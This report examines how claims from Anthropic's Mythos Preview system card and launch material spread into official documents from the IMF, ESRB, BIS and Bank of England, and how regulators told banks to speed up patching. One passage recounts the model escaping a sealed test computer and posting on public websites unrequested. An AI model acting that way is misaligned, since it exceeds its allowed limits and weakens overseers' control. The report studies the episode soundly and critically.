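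*Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite*, a Bloomberg article in The Star, says the apparent urgency of the Washington meeting helped put senior officials and bankers abroad on high alert. They were responding partly to how Bessent and Powell had reacted. That was reasonable, since two well-informed officials do not summon the heads of the biggest banks lightly. Those abroad could tell from the meeting that the Americans were worried, but they learned very little about what the Americans knew.

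### What officials said at the spring meetings

Finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington the following week for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times article in The Irish Times, says concern about Mythos dominated the discussions. But the Bloomberg article in The Star says the war in the Middle East dominated them, and describes Mythos as an added source of dread.

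Bailey told the Financial Times that the model was "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company but said of the technology that "if it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad", and she saw no governance framework able to deal with it. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said it "requires our full attention" and wanted to raise it with his counterparts. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said the power of AI tools to find and exploit flaws had "moved a lot faster than many expected". Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said there was no immediate attack or crisis, but that AI was changing the landscape.

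None of the five named the system card in these remarks. Their comments are too general to trace to any document, and officials rarely cite sources when they talk to reporters, so they or their staff may still have read it. But the press coverage suggests that the information came from the launch announcement. The Financial Times quoted the announcement at length, including the claim that the model had found serious flaws in "every" major operating system and browser. The word "every" does not appear in the matching passages of the card.

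Bailey also asked at Columbia to what extent the new model could identify vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. Anthropic had published part of the answer a week earlier in the card and the technical blog post. But it had published almost nothing about the financial system, which was Bailey's responsibility. Bloomberg's reporters noted that none of Anthropic's examples specifically concerned financial institutions. The closest was a browser flaw that let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

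Clark was also in Washington that week. At a conference on 13 April, he said that Mythos would not be the last such system, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). Officials in the city could therefore hear about the model from one of the company's founders, as well as from the press and each other.

On Wednesday 15 April, G7 finance chiefs discussed Mythos and the need for an international body or framework to oversee AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), the G20 body that monitors the global financial system, also discussed the model that day and began gathering information from its members. Macklem, who chairs the FSB's main committee for monitoring risks, said the board would share what it had "so that everybody is working with the right information".

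This was an unusual role for the FSB, which Bailey chairs. According to Bloomberg, it had mostly left cyber risk to smaller groups such as the G7, because some members did not want to be open about their weaknesses in a group that includes China. The FSB was also trying to pool knowledge that few of its members had.

### Unequal briefings and access

Some European regulators and executives told the Financial Times that they had been left uninformed, because most of them had not been able to test Mythos Preview and judge the threat for themselves. An executive at a big European bank thought that the threat was clearly serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to tell. Members of the Financial Stability Board worried that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage.

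Access was uneven inside the United States as well. Anthropic had briefed CISA before the release, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the agency still did not have the model, while some other government agencies were using it. The comparison below covers American and European institutions.

| Institution | Private information | Access to the model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
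| CISA | Briefing before release | None on 21 April | Nextgov, Axios |
| US Treasury | Bessent's call with Amodei, a week before release | Its technology team was seeking access in mid-April | Varghese, The Star |
| Large US banks | Meeting with Bessent and Powell on 7 April | Several were working with it by mid-April | Bloomberg, The Irish Times |
| European regulators | Some said they had been left in the dark | Most had not been able to test it by mid-April | The Irish Times |

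British banks were still waiting for access to the model at the end of May. *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (Milliken, 2026) quotes Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, as saying on 29 May that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but that the matter was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". This fits TheWrap's report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause wider access. The unequal access therefore partly resulted from American government policy, and Anthropic could not have ended it simply by choosing more partners. Bailey objected that national solutions would fail because banks are so interconnected. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so.

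Bailey had meanwhile asked Anthropic to brief the FSB, and on 18 May Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that the company would do so. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board on what Mythos has been* describes it as a briefing for G20 finance ministries and central banks on weaknesses the model had been finding in the global financial system. An FSB spokesperson welcomed engagement with Anthropic and other firms. The agreement became public almost six weeks after the card was published, and seven weeks after Bessent's call with Amodei. Rodríguez Fernández sees the briefing as a turning point, the first time global regulators had treated an AI developer as important to the financial system. He relies on the same newspaper report, which described only a plan, so his account does not confirm that the briefing took place in May.

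A public card should matter most to an authority that gets no such briefing. Officials whom Anthropic briefs can ask which banking software the company has examined or how long repairs will take, and those with access to the model can run tests. Everyone else depends on what the developer publishes and how the press reports it. The card includes caveats that the launch announcement leaves out, such as the model's failure on one cyber range and the weak defences of the others, so a central bank that relied on the announcement alone would have had a more alarming picture. The card also avoids the FSB's difficulty with secrecy, since every member, including China, can read it.

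Little evidence suggests that officials without briefings used the card this way in April. European regulators were complaining that they lacked information more than a week after Anthropic published it. Some may not have opened the card, but it would not have met their main need, which was to learn which flaws affected their own banks. Anthropic was withholding the details of most flaws until they were fixed.

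## How do a card's claims get into official documents?

Between May and July 2026, financial authorities published their own assessments of Mythos Preview and similar models. Anyone can compare their wording with Anthropic's and look up the sources they list, which is impossible with a remark to a reporter. Five texts are useful here:

- a blog post from the IMF;
- a longer Note by IMF economists;
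- a report from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for risks to the whole financial system;
- a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own;
- a letter from Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England.

Only the IMF Note has the system card in its reference list.

### From "major" to "every" to "all"

Anthropic described the same finding in three documents on 7 April. In the card, Anthropic says the model could find and exploit zero-days "in major operating systems and web browsers". In the launch announcement, it says the model had found thousands of them "in every major operating system and every major web browser". The technical blog post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), makes the strongest claim, that the model could find and exploit zero-days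 in every major operating system and browser "when directed by a user to do so".

The three versions are consistent, since a model that can break into every major operating system can also break into some. But a bank supervisor learns more from "every". Someone who reads only the card has to ask whether banks' systems are affected. The announcement seems to answer that question, though not precisely, because Anthropic gives examples of major systems there, such as Linux, but no full list.

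The IMF used the strong version in its blog post of 7 May, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), which says Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, "even when used by non-experts". The remark about non-experts suggests that the IMF drew on the technical post, where Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no security training who asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Anthropic does not mention these engineers in the announcement or in the card's cyber section. The IMF gives no source, so its staff could also have got the point from the press.

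Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) write in the IMF Note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that the model found thousands of serious zero-days "across every major operating system and web browser". Anthropic had been slightly more careful in one passage of its announcement, where it said that the thousands of severe flaws include "some" in each of these systems. One of the Note's two examples is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that is neither an operating system nor a browser. Carlini and colleagues say this flaw is not critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack.

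Carlini and colleagues also qualify the word "thousands". Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. If that rate held for the rest, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of serious ones, but the researchers say they cannot be certain of this. Anthropic left this qualification out of its announcement, so officials who relied on the announcement would not have seen it.

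The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) varies in how it describes the flaws. The summary and introduction place them in "major operating systems and widely used software", which is close to the card's wording. The section on finding flaws adds the word "all" and extends the list to commercial software and systems "previously considered fully secure". Anthropic had more modestly called its best example, OpenBSD, one of the most security-hardened operating systems. The ESRB also applies the claim to frontier models in general, citing Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples.

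| Document | Where the flaws are | How the claim is presented |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card | "in major operating systems and web browsers" | Result of Anthropic's tests |
| Anthropic, launch announcement | "in every major operating system and every major web browser" | Result of Anthropic's tests |
| Carlini and colleagues, technical post | Same words as the announcement | Result of Anthropic's tests, when a user directs the model |
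| IMF, blog post | "in every major operating system and web browser" | Fact, with no source |
| Adrian and colleagues, IMF Note | "across every major operating system and web browser" | Fact, from "internal testing" |
| ESRB, summary | "across major operating systems and widely used software" | "Reported" ability of frontier models |
| ESRB, section on finding flaws | "across all major operating systems, commercial software and other ICT systems" | What frontier models can "reportedly" do |

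Think tanks also repeated the strong version of the claim. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), states as fact that the model "autonomously identified and exploited" zero-days in every major operating system and browser. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) uses similar words in a July policy paper but presents them as Anthropic's reason for withholding the model. Anthropic itself had claimed less autonomy, writing that the model found "nearly all" of the flaws and developed "many" of the exploits without human steering.

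None of these writers offers independent evidence for "every". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model, but its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers hacking puzzles and simulated attacks, not searches for new flaws in Windows or Linux. Anthropic withheld most of the details because more than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet. Carlini and colleagues admit that this makes some claims hard to check. They published digital fingerprints of the withheld reports so that readers could later confirm Anthropic had them in April.

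The ESRB nevertheless says in a footnote that the available evidence on frontier models is "broadly consistent and corroborative", without listing that evidence. Agreement between several reports is weak evidence if they repeat the same company's announcement. An official who read "every major operating system" in papers from the IMF, CSIS and Carnegie could easily have treated them as three independent sources, though the claim came from only one.

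### Which sources the authorities list

| Document | System card | Other Anthropic material | AISI | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, blog post, 7 May | No | No | No | No |
| Adrian and colleagues, IMF Note, 30 June | Yes | Launch announcement, safety framework, safeguards page | Yes | CBS interview with the IMF's head |
| ESRB, report, July | No | No | Yes | No |
| BIS Bulletin 129, July | No | Technical post | Yes | Reuters |
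| Bailey's letter, 9 July | No | Web page counting the flaws found | Yes, on GPT-5.5 | No |

Four of the five texts from these authorities refer to AISI's work, three refer to Anthropic material other than the card, and one refers to the card.

The BIS paper has the most academic reference list. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) cites the technical post when it introduces the model, AISI for test results, and Reuters for a report that the European Central Bank would question banks about the model. It also uses its own data, such as a sixfold jump in monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser after Anthropic announced Mythos. The technical post is Anthropic's most detailed account of the cyber work, so Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues had evidently read beyond the launch publicity. The card would have added little for their purposes, since Anthropic refers readers to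 that post for the detailed results.

Bailey (2026) was answering Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. He cites AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to show that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind. For Anthropic's results, he cites a company web page and says Anthropic "claimed" to have identified 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software by 22 May. The words "claimed" and "candidate" make clear that the count was Anthropic's own and that many of the flaws still needed checking.

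The ESRB takes its only benchmark from AISI. A footnote describes the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, "which we estimate would take a human operator 20 hours to complete". The estimate is presumably AISI's, because the ESRB refers readers to AISI for a fuller description and mentions no tests of its own, and a drafter seems to have copied the sentence without changing the "we". The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also draws on AISI. In a copy held by the Council of the EU, an early footnote links to the AISI post where the ESRB got its graph, and other footnotes link to the EU's own cybersecurity bodies.

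AISI is a useful source for a central bank because it is a government body with no model to sell, and it gives models from different companies the same tests. Aldasoro and colleagues could use its results to show that GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos on the hardest tasks, so the problem extended beyond one company. Anthropic's April card could not have shown this, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later.

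Papers that cite the same AISI report can still give different figures. Adrian and colleagues put Mythos's success rate on expert-level tasks at 73% and Aldasoro and colleagues put it at 68.6%, both citing the institute's report of 13 April. The difference may arise because the BIS graph comes from a second AISI report, dated 30 April.

Official papers also lag behind the models. The four later texts all came out after Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but none lists it. The ESRB stopped collecting data on 1 June, and the others were probably far along by then.

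### How the IMF economists used the card

The IMF Note by Adrian and colleagues is the best evidence of the card's direct influence. It has a one-page box on Mythos, describes the card in an annex as Anthropic's most comprehensive pre-release safety evaluation, and lists the card in its references. It gives the card's length as 244 pages. The version of 8 April has 245, including an added page of corrections, so Adrian and colleagues may have used the earlier version, which Anthropic replaced after a day.

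In the annex, the economists tell readers where to find each topic in the card, but they mistakenly give section titles from their own Note. For model welfare, for example, they point to "Gaps and Challenges in the Current Regulatory Architecture". Cyber, alignment, welfare and general capabilities are sections 3 to 6 of the card, and the titles given for them are those of the Note's third to sixth sections. The four parts of the card's cyber section also match the first four subheadings of the Note's third section. Someone probably mistook the card's section numbers for cross-references within the Note and replaced them with titles. If so, a drafter had used the card's contents list, but nobody checked the annex against the card.

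The box also misattributes a quotation. The economists say that Anthropic "explicitly stated" in the system card that it had not trained the model to have its cyber abilities, and that these had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The passage they quote comes from the technical post by Carlini and colleagues and does not appear in the card's cyber section. Anthropic published both documents, so the statement is still the company's, but the error makes the card look more influential than it was.

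The misplaced quotation matters because the economists base a policy argument on it. If dangerous cyber skills can emerge from general progress, authorities cannot deal with the problem by watching only the models built for hacking. The ESRB makes a related argument without giving a source. It says the developers had trained their models to write good code rather than to find weaknesses, and infers that a model trained to find weaknesses could be even more capable. The economists and the ESRB both rely on an account of training that only the developer could have given them, and neither says how it could be checked.

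The economists also shortened some test results in ways that changed their meaning. They report that the model scored 84% for exploiting flaws in Firefox. Anthropic's card reports 250 trials, and Carlini and colleagues count 181 working exploits and 29 partial successes. If these are the same trials, the model fully succeeded in 72% of them, and the 84% includes the partial successes. The economists also report a score of 83.1% for "vulnerability research" on the CyberGym benchmark, but the card describes an easier task, reproducing a known flaw from a description.

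The largest distortion concerns the model's escape from a sealed computer. Adrian and colleagues write that it "sent an unsolicited email to a researcher". The simulated user had asked the model to contact the researcher, and only its later posts on public websites were unrequested. Adrian and colleagues also omit that this was an earlier version of the model. A finance official who read only the box would think the model had decided by itself to contact the researcher.

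The Note's argument for relying less on developers probably does owe something to the card. Adrian and colleagues cite the model's perfect score on Cybench, which Anthropic itself considers too easy, and use this to warn that supervisors may underestimate a model if they depend on benchmarks or on its developer's assurances. They add that system cards are useful but "not substitutes for" internationally coordinated oversight.

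### What happened to the caveats

Anthropic put most of the caveats about its cyber results at the end of the cyber section, in its summary of outside testing. The simulated networks were so poorly defended that the results show only that the model can attack "at least small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture". The model failed on the industrial network. It also found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs.

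The Firefox test was also limited because Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and other protections, and almost every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since fixed. Without those two flaws, the model still did better than its predecessors.

Another caveat is that the results may understate what the model can do. The testers used an early version and limited how much text it could process, and its results were still improving when it reached the limit. Anthropic therefore calls the results a lower bound. Quoting only the successes or only the failures would misstate the danger.

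Bailey comes closest to stating the card's main limitation, although he does not cite the card. He writes that success in simulations does not by itself show that models could reliably attack "well-defended real-world targets". He adds that the best models struggle to work persistently and covertly in realistic conditions, cost a lot to use at scale and remain restricted to trusted partners. He warns that these limits may not last.

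The caveat in Bailey's letter probably came from AISI. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute had found that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks without human help, and Bailey says in his letter that the Bank draws on the institute's expertise. An authority can therefore reach the same caveat as a system card without reading the card.

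The ESRB puts its qualifications in footnotes. The main text of the summary says that frontier models can carry out "fully automated" attacks on complex systems. One footnote explains that the whole attack is not fully autonomous, but that models can form part of a process that runs without human intervention. Another says that data on real-world use are limited. The ESRB also reports that the latest models can complete every step of AISI's simulated attack, but it doesn't mention how weak the defences were in such simulations.

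Aldasoro and colleagues, the BIS economists, write that Mythos took over the whole simulated network "in some attempts", but on the next page they less carefully call it the first model that can "reliably link steps" and adapt them to its targets. They do not mention the missing defences either. They estimate that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models. These are prices for processing about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, and are not evidence that the cheaper models would succeed. The economists call such costs "not prohibitive", while Bailey treats cost as a limit on attackers with few resources.

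In its blog post, the IMF mentions none of the limits reported in the card but adds two others: few people had access to such models, and closed software made for the financial industry is harder to attack than open-source software. The second point is useful to banks, and the card's cyber section makes no similar point. In the IMF Note, Adrian and colleagues also say that AI is less effective against custom-built systems, but the box on Mythos includes the successes reported in the card and none of the failures.

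So the one text that cites the card includes fewer of the card's stated limits than Bailey's letter, which doesn't cite the card. Space is part of the reason, since the economists had one page for the whole episode and Bailey had seven for a general assessment. But the limits take up only a few lines in the card, and the economists could have covered them in one sentence.

No authority mentions the model's failure on the industrial network. The omission matters less for banks' own computers than for the power and telecoms networks that banks depend on, which the IMF and Bailey both warn about. One failure, under a limit on how much the model could process, is weak evidence that such systems are safe, but it would still have been relevant to the IMF's and Bailey's argument.

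### "Low" risk and systemic risk

Anthropic concludes in the card that "catastrophic risks remain low", while the ESRB warns that attacks using frontier models could "severely disrupt" the financial system. They are assessing different dangers, since the ESRB's subject is cyberattacks, which are not among the risks behind Anthropic's conclusion.

The ESRB does not estimate a probability either. It describes three scenarios, from thefts at small banks to a coordinated attack on payment systems, and says they do not indicate how likely such events are. The ESRB is also considering a future in which attackers have these models, whereas Anthropic was judging one model that it had restricted, so they could both be right. The card's cyber section gives no overall rating of cyber risk for authorities to adopt or dispute, so each had to form its own view from the test results.

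### What reaches legislators

Legislators often learn about a model in ways that leave no citations. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that Anthropic executives briefed the House Homeland Security Committee on Mythos in May. A member who later quotes a finding could have heard it at the briefing, read it in the card or seen it on the news.

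Claims can also become much stronger in debate. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records an exchange in the British Parliament on 16 June in which a member told a minister that Mythos and Fable were "anticipated to be able to break any other AI system" and could put all critical industries into meltdown. This goes far beyond anything in the card's cyber section. The member gave no source for the prediction in that part of the exchange.

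The card's alignment chapter has reached a different policy audience and given outsiders an argument to answer, which a table of cyber scores rarely does. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes Anthropic's separate alignment risk update and discusses the card's account of earlier versions of the model. The institute rejects the card's comparison of the model to a skilled mountain guide who takes clients to more dangerous places. It argues that clients can stay off the mountain, whereas people living with AI are more like passengers on a plane.

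The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment that a large group of experts wrote for governments, came out in February. It cannot have drawn on the Mythos Preview card, which came out later.

### What a citation can show

The IMF Note lists the card in its references, but this does not show that the card changed the Note's recommendations. The Note calls Mythos an "illustrative example" of broader trends, and much of its advice, such as closer oversight of shared technology suppliers, continues work that the IMF had published before Anthropic announced the model. Most of the recommendations would probably have been the same if the Note had drawn only on the launch announcement and AISI's tests.

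A missing citation proves even less. Blog posts and official letters seldom have full reference lists, while BIS economists write in an academic style, so citation counts partly reflect the type of document. The ESRB's staff could have read the whole card and still preferred to cite a government body. Anthropic's Glasswing page directs readers to the card for its full evaluation methods and safety tests, so anyone who started with the launch material could easily find it.

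Details that appear in only one likely source are better evidence. The IMF's remark about non-experts suggests that the technical post, or an article based on it, influenced the blog post. The stray "we" in the ESRB's footnote suggests that the ESRB copied directly from AISI. The best evidence that the card was a source is the jumbled section titles in the IMF annex, because they closely follow the card's numbering.

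Even a clear textual link doesn't show that the card affected a decision. To show that, a researcher would need drafts, internal emails or interviews in which officials said that something in the card had changed their minds. In the five financial texts, the warning about exhausted benchmarks is the clearest candidate for the card's influence. The other main cyber claims were also available from Anthropic's announcement, its technical post or AISI, and the authorities mostly cited those sources.

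## What did financial authorities ask of banks?

Financial authorities mostly asked banks to repair software faster without breaking it. From April 2026, authorities in Singapore, Britain and the European Union issued advice on AI models that can find software flaws in bulk. Almost all of it concerns patching, the routine work of installing suppliers' fixes. Little of it created new legal duties. The firmest demand came from the European Central Bank (ECB), which gave large banks until 31 October to submit a plan. In the United States, the framework that bank examiners received in November covered banks' own use of AI instead.

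### Why hurried patching causes outages

Until recently, banks usually had time to install patches carefully. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (25 June 2026) explains that discoveries of flaws in major software were rare and often made by security researchers. Suppliers usually had 90 days to produce a patch before the flaw became public. Human experts needed days or weeks to build a working attack. The ESRB says frontier models can now build one in minutes or hours.

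Banks need time to install a patch safely. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, lists the steps. Staff check that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, work out which systems and services it affects, and assign it to the right team, which prepares, tests and deploys the fix. Old technology and large numbers of outside software components slow this down. An untested patch can stop customers' payments if it changes behaviour that a payment system relies on.

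A surge of newly found flaws therefore forces banks to choose between patching quickly and testing thoroughly. If they test every patch as thoroughly as before, known flaws stay open for longer, just when attackers need less time to exploit them. If they test less, they are more likely to install a patch that causes an outage, which can stop customers from paying their rent, as an attack can.

The surge has already reached some suppliers. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, normally reports fewer than five flaws a month in its products. In May 2026 it reported 26, and said that frontier models scanning its code had found most of them. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times the normal rate according to the Bank of England. The BIS economists reported a sixfold rise, so the size of the increase depends on what one counts.

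A hypothetical bank illustrates what such a surge could do. It has ten suppliers that each normally issue five fixes a month, so 50 fixes arrive monthly. Fully testing a fix takes four tester-days. The bank's ten testers each work 20 days a month, so they have just enough time to test all 50. If one fully tested fix in 500 still causes an outage, the bank can expect 0.1 outages a month from patching, or about one every ten months.

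Now suppose every supplier has a month like Palo Alto's May, and 260 fixes arrive. To test them all, the existing testers would have to cut each test from four days to about six hours. Suppose also that one in 100 of these hastily tested fixes causes an outage.

| What the bank does | Fixes installed | Fixes left waiting | Expected outages that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month, full tests | 50 | 0 | 0.1 |
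| Surge, full tests, same staff | 50 | 210 | 0.1 |
| Surge, six-hour tests, same staff | 260 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Surge, full tests, 52 testers | 260 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the bank rushes the changes, it has 26 times as many outages as in a normal month. If it hires 42 more testers and doesn't rush, it still has about five times as many, because it makes five times as many changes and each carries some risk. If it keeps its old routine, it avoids the extra outages but ends the month with 210 known flaws that attackers may be able to use.

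A real bank would have some ways to reduce this work. Suppliers often bundle fixes, so the number of installations would grow by less than the number of flaws. The bank could also sort the fixes and fully test only the urgent ones. If sorting takes a fifth of a day per fix, it uses 52 tester-days and leaves enough time for 37 full tests. That works if no more than 37 fixes are urgent and staff identify them correctly. The surge may also fade once suppliers have cleared the old flaws from their code, though the Bank of England tells firms to plan for a lasting increase.

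### Singapore's advisory and taskforce

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, was among the first to issue written advice. It sent an advisory to all financial institutions on 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026), a summary by the compliance consultancy Waystone, MAS was responding to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive security work. MAS expected similar models from other companies and warned that access might not stay restricted.

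Much of the advisory would have been sensible in any year. MAS asked institutions to confirm that they had basic protections such as extra login checks for privileged accounts, up-to-date patches and networks divided into separate zones. It also asked them to keep backups that nobody can alter, rehearse recovery and share information about threats. A spokesperson gave Bloomberg much the same message, as reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore urges banks to fix security gaps amid Mythos AI fears* (2026).

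Other parts were specific to AI. Institutions were to assess whether their patching could keep up with the speed at which models find flaws, and whether their security teams could handle the volume. They were also to explore using AI in their own defences. Where a bank could not install a patch straight away, MAS suggested virtual patching, which means putting a filter in front of the vulnerable system to block known attacks on the flaw and leaving the software unchanged until the permanent fix is ready. This reduces the pressure to choose between rushing a patch and leaving the system exposed, but an attacker who gets around the filter can still reach the flaw, and MAS treated virtual patching as a temporary measure.

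MAS also told institutions to follow developments in AI models, which might well lead a security team to read system cards. But Waystone mentions only regulators, industry bodies and cybersecurity communities as sources of guidance.

In early May, around the time MAS met the heads of major financial institutions, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency wrote to the owners of critical computer systems. *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026) reports that the agency urged them to commission a review at board level, so that boards would not leave the problem to their IT departments.

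On 28 July MAS and the banks' trade association, ABS, announced a joint taskforce, whose members had been working together since May. It includes the banks DBS, OCBC and UOB, the Singapore Exchange and two companies that run payment services. Its jobs are to share experience, try out AI security tools and draft guidance on new controls (MAS and ABS, 2026). So more than three months after the advisory, the authorities were still working out what banks should do beyond the basics.

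### Britain's joint statement

The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury's *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* followed on 15 May. The three authorities write that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber work, and do so faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They ask firms to act in five areas, which the Bank of England summarises in its July report:

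- **Governance:** boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to set strategy, and budgets should reflect the threat, including the danger from old systems that suppliers no longer support.
- **Flaws:** firms should sort and fix flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate, while limiting the disruption this can cause.
- **Suppliers:** firms should know which outside software they use, including open-source components, and be ready to deal with many flaws that others find in it.
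- **Protection:** firms should restrict access to systems and data, and consider automated defences that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks.
- **Recovery:** firms should be able to respond quickly and restore services after disruption.

According to Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), the statement introduces no new requirements but signals how the FCA expects firms to interpret existing ones. This can matter to banks because the rules on resilience are broad. After May, a bank would find it harder to defend a slow monthly patching cycle by claiming that nobody had warned it.

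The statement's request to fix flaws "faster" gives no timescale. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), through which British financial firms and authorities prepare for disruption, went further in guidance published on 4 June. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports that the time firms take to fix flaws may need to shrink from weeks to days. Because this is guidance, missing that target would not in itself break a rule. But a bank that tests and installs patches once a month would have to reorganise that work to meet it.

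In June, the FSB began a wider consultation on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI. It mainly covers how financial firms use AI, though the Bank of England says parts of it are relevant to cyber risk from frontier models. Bailey, as the FSB's chair, gave more direct advice in late August, telling financial institutions and their technology suppliers to prepare for more flaws and faster patching (ABA Banking Journal, *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks*, 2026).

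### The Bank of England's three scenarios

In July the Bank of England considered how these AI models could affect the financial system. It thought the outcome depended on how much the models improve, how soon malicious actors obtain them, and how quickly firms get better at finding and fixing flaws. It was too uncertain about these factors to make a single forecast, so it described three indicative scenarios.

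In the best case, firms adapt in time, and attackers don't gain much better models or get existing ones quickly. The number of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable. Banks still have to patch continuously at high volume, and some patches may cause outages. Banks may also come to depend on a few AI companies for their defences.

The middle scenario assumes that models improve but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on their own. The largest banks strengthen their systems, and the danger moves to the suppliers they share. A break-in at one small supplier, or a precautionary shutdown, could affect several banks at once. Trouble could also start in telecoms or energy and spread to finance.

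In the worst case, models become much better at cyberattacks, malicious actors obtain them quickly and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog of known flaws rises sharply. Attackers could exploit the same weakness at many institutions, or banks might rush out untested patches. Suppliers might be unable to help all their clients at once, and the disruption could reach payments, trading and settlement. If nobody could tell how bad the damage was, people might lose confidence in institutions that were still working.

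The Bank expects patching to become substantially faster and more frequent in every scenario, and errors to increase as a result. This explains why regulators could agree on patching while still unsure how dangerous the models were. Patching is worth doing even if no attacker ever gets a model like Mythos, because defenders will keep using such models to find software flaws, and someone has to install the fixes.

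The report also goes well beyond patching. The Bank asks whether firms can currently recover from an attack well enough for the services that matter most to financial stability. One option is to require banks to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service while the main systems are down. The Bank also wants to put Britain's regime for critical outside suppliers into operation, and to test the financial system against disruption that hits many firms at once. In July most of these were questions for the authorities, and they could cost banks much more than the measures in the May statement.

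### The European warning and the ECB's deadline

The ESRB cannot give orders to banks. Its June warning is mainly for their supervisors, and it identifies four areas of weakness: the time available to patch, the skill of defenders, dependence on a few AI companies and other suppliers, and the authorities' own ability to keep up. The ESRB wants supervisors to give cyber risk appropriate priority and make sure banks' boards are committed, have clear lines of responsibility and invest accordingly. It relies on existing law for this, chiefly the EU's 2022 regulation on digital operational resilience, which requires financial firms to manage technology risks.

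In one demand that has little to do with ordinary resilience rules, the ESRB's warning calls for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new frontier models, since the leading AI companies are outside the EU. The ESRB adds that access for only some institutions or countries would fragment the EU's single market in finance. European regulators had complained in April that they could not test Mythos, and the warning made that complaint a formal policy position. The ESRB wants access to the models themselves and does not mention developers' safety reports.

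The ESRB is also more pessimistic than the Bank of England. It expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short to medium term, because banks have to keep services running and obey regulations while they upgrade. The Bank leaves the question open and notes that, for now, defenders may find frontier models easier to use than attackers do, since developers restrict access and heavy use is expensive. That advantage weakens with time, because the Bank also cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Counted from April, that lag would put a freely available model as capable as Mythos between August and December 2026.

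The ECB, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, had more power to act. It wrote to their chief executives. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, each bank had to assess the changing threat without delay and draw up an action plan with concrete measures, assigned responsibilities, a timetable, and the staff and money to carry it out. Banks had to submit their plans to their supervisory teams by 31 October. Supervisors would discuss each plan with the bank and monitor progress, and the ECB would compare all the plans and share its conclusions.

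Here the bank has to produce a document that a supervisor can read and criticise, which makes it harder for the bank to agree with the advice and then change nothing. The ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027, presumably because the same people would work on both. But the 31 October deadline was only for plans, and the improvements could come much later. If the estimate for open-weight models is right, some banks would still have been starting work when attackers gained comparable tools.

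The three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the regulation of banking, insurance and securities markets, supported the ESRB's warning. They said they were working with national regulators to clarify what supervisors expect under the existing rules.

### The American framework is about banks' own AI

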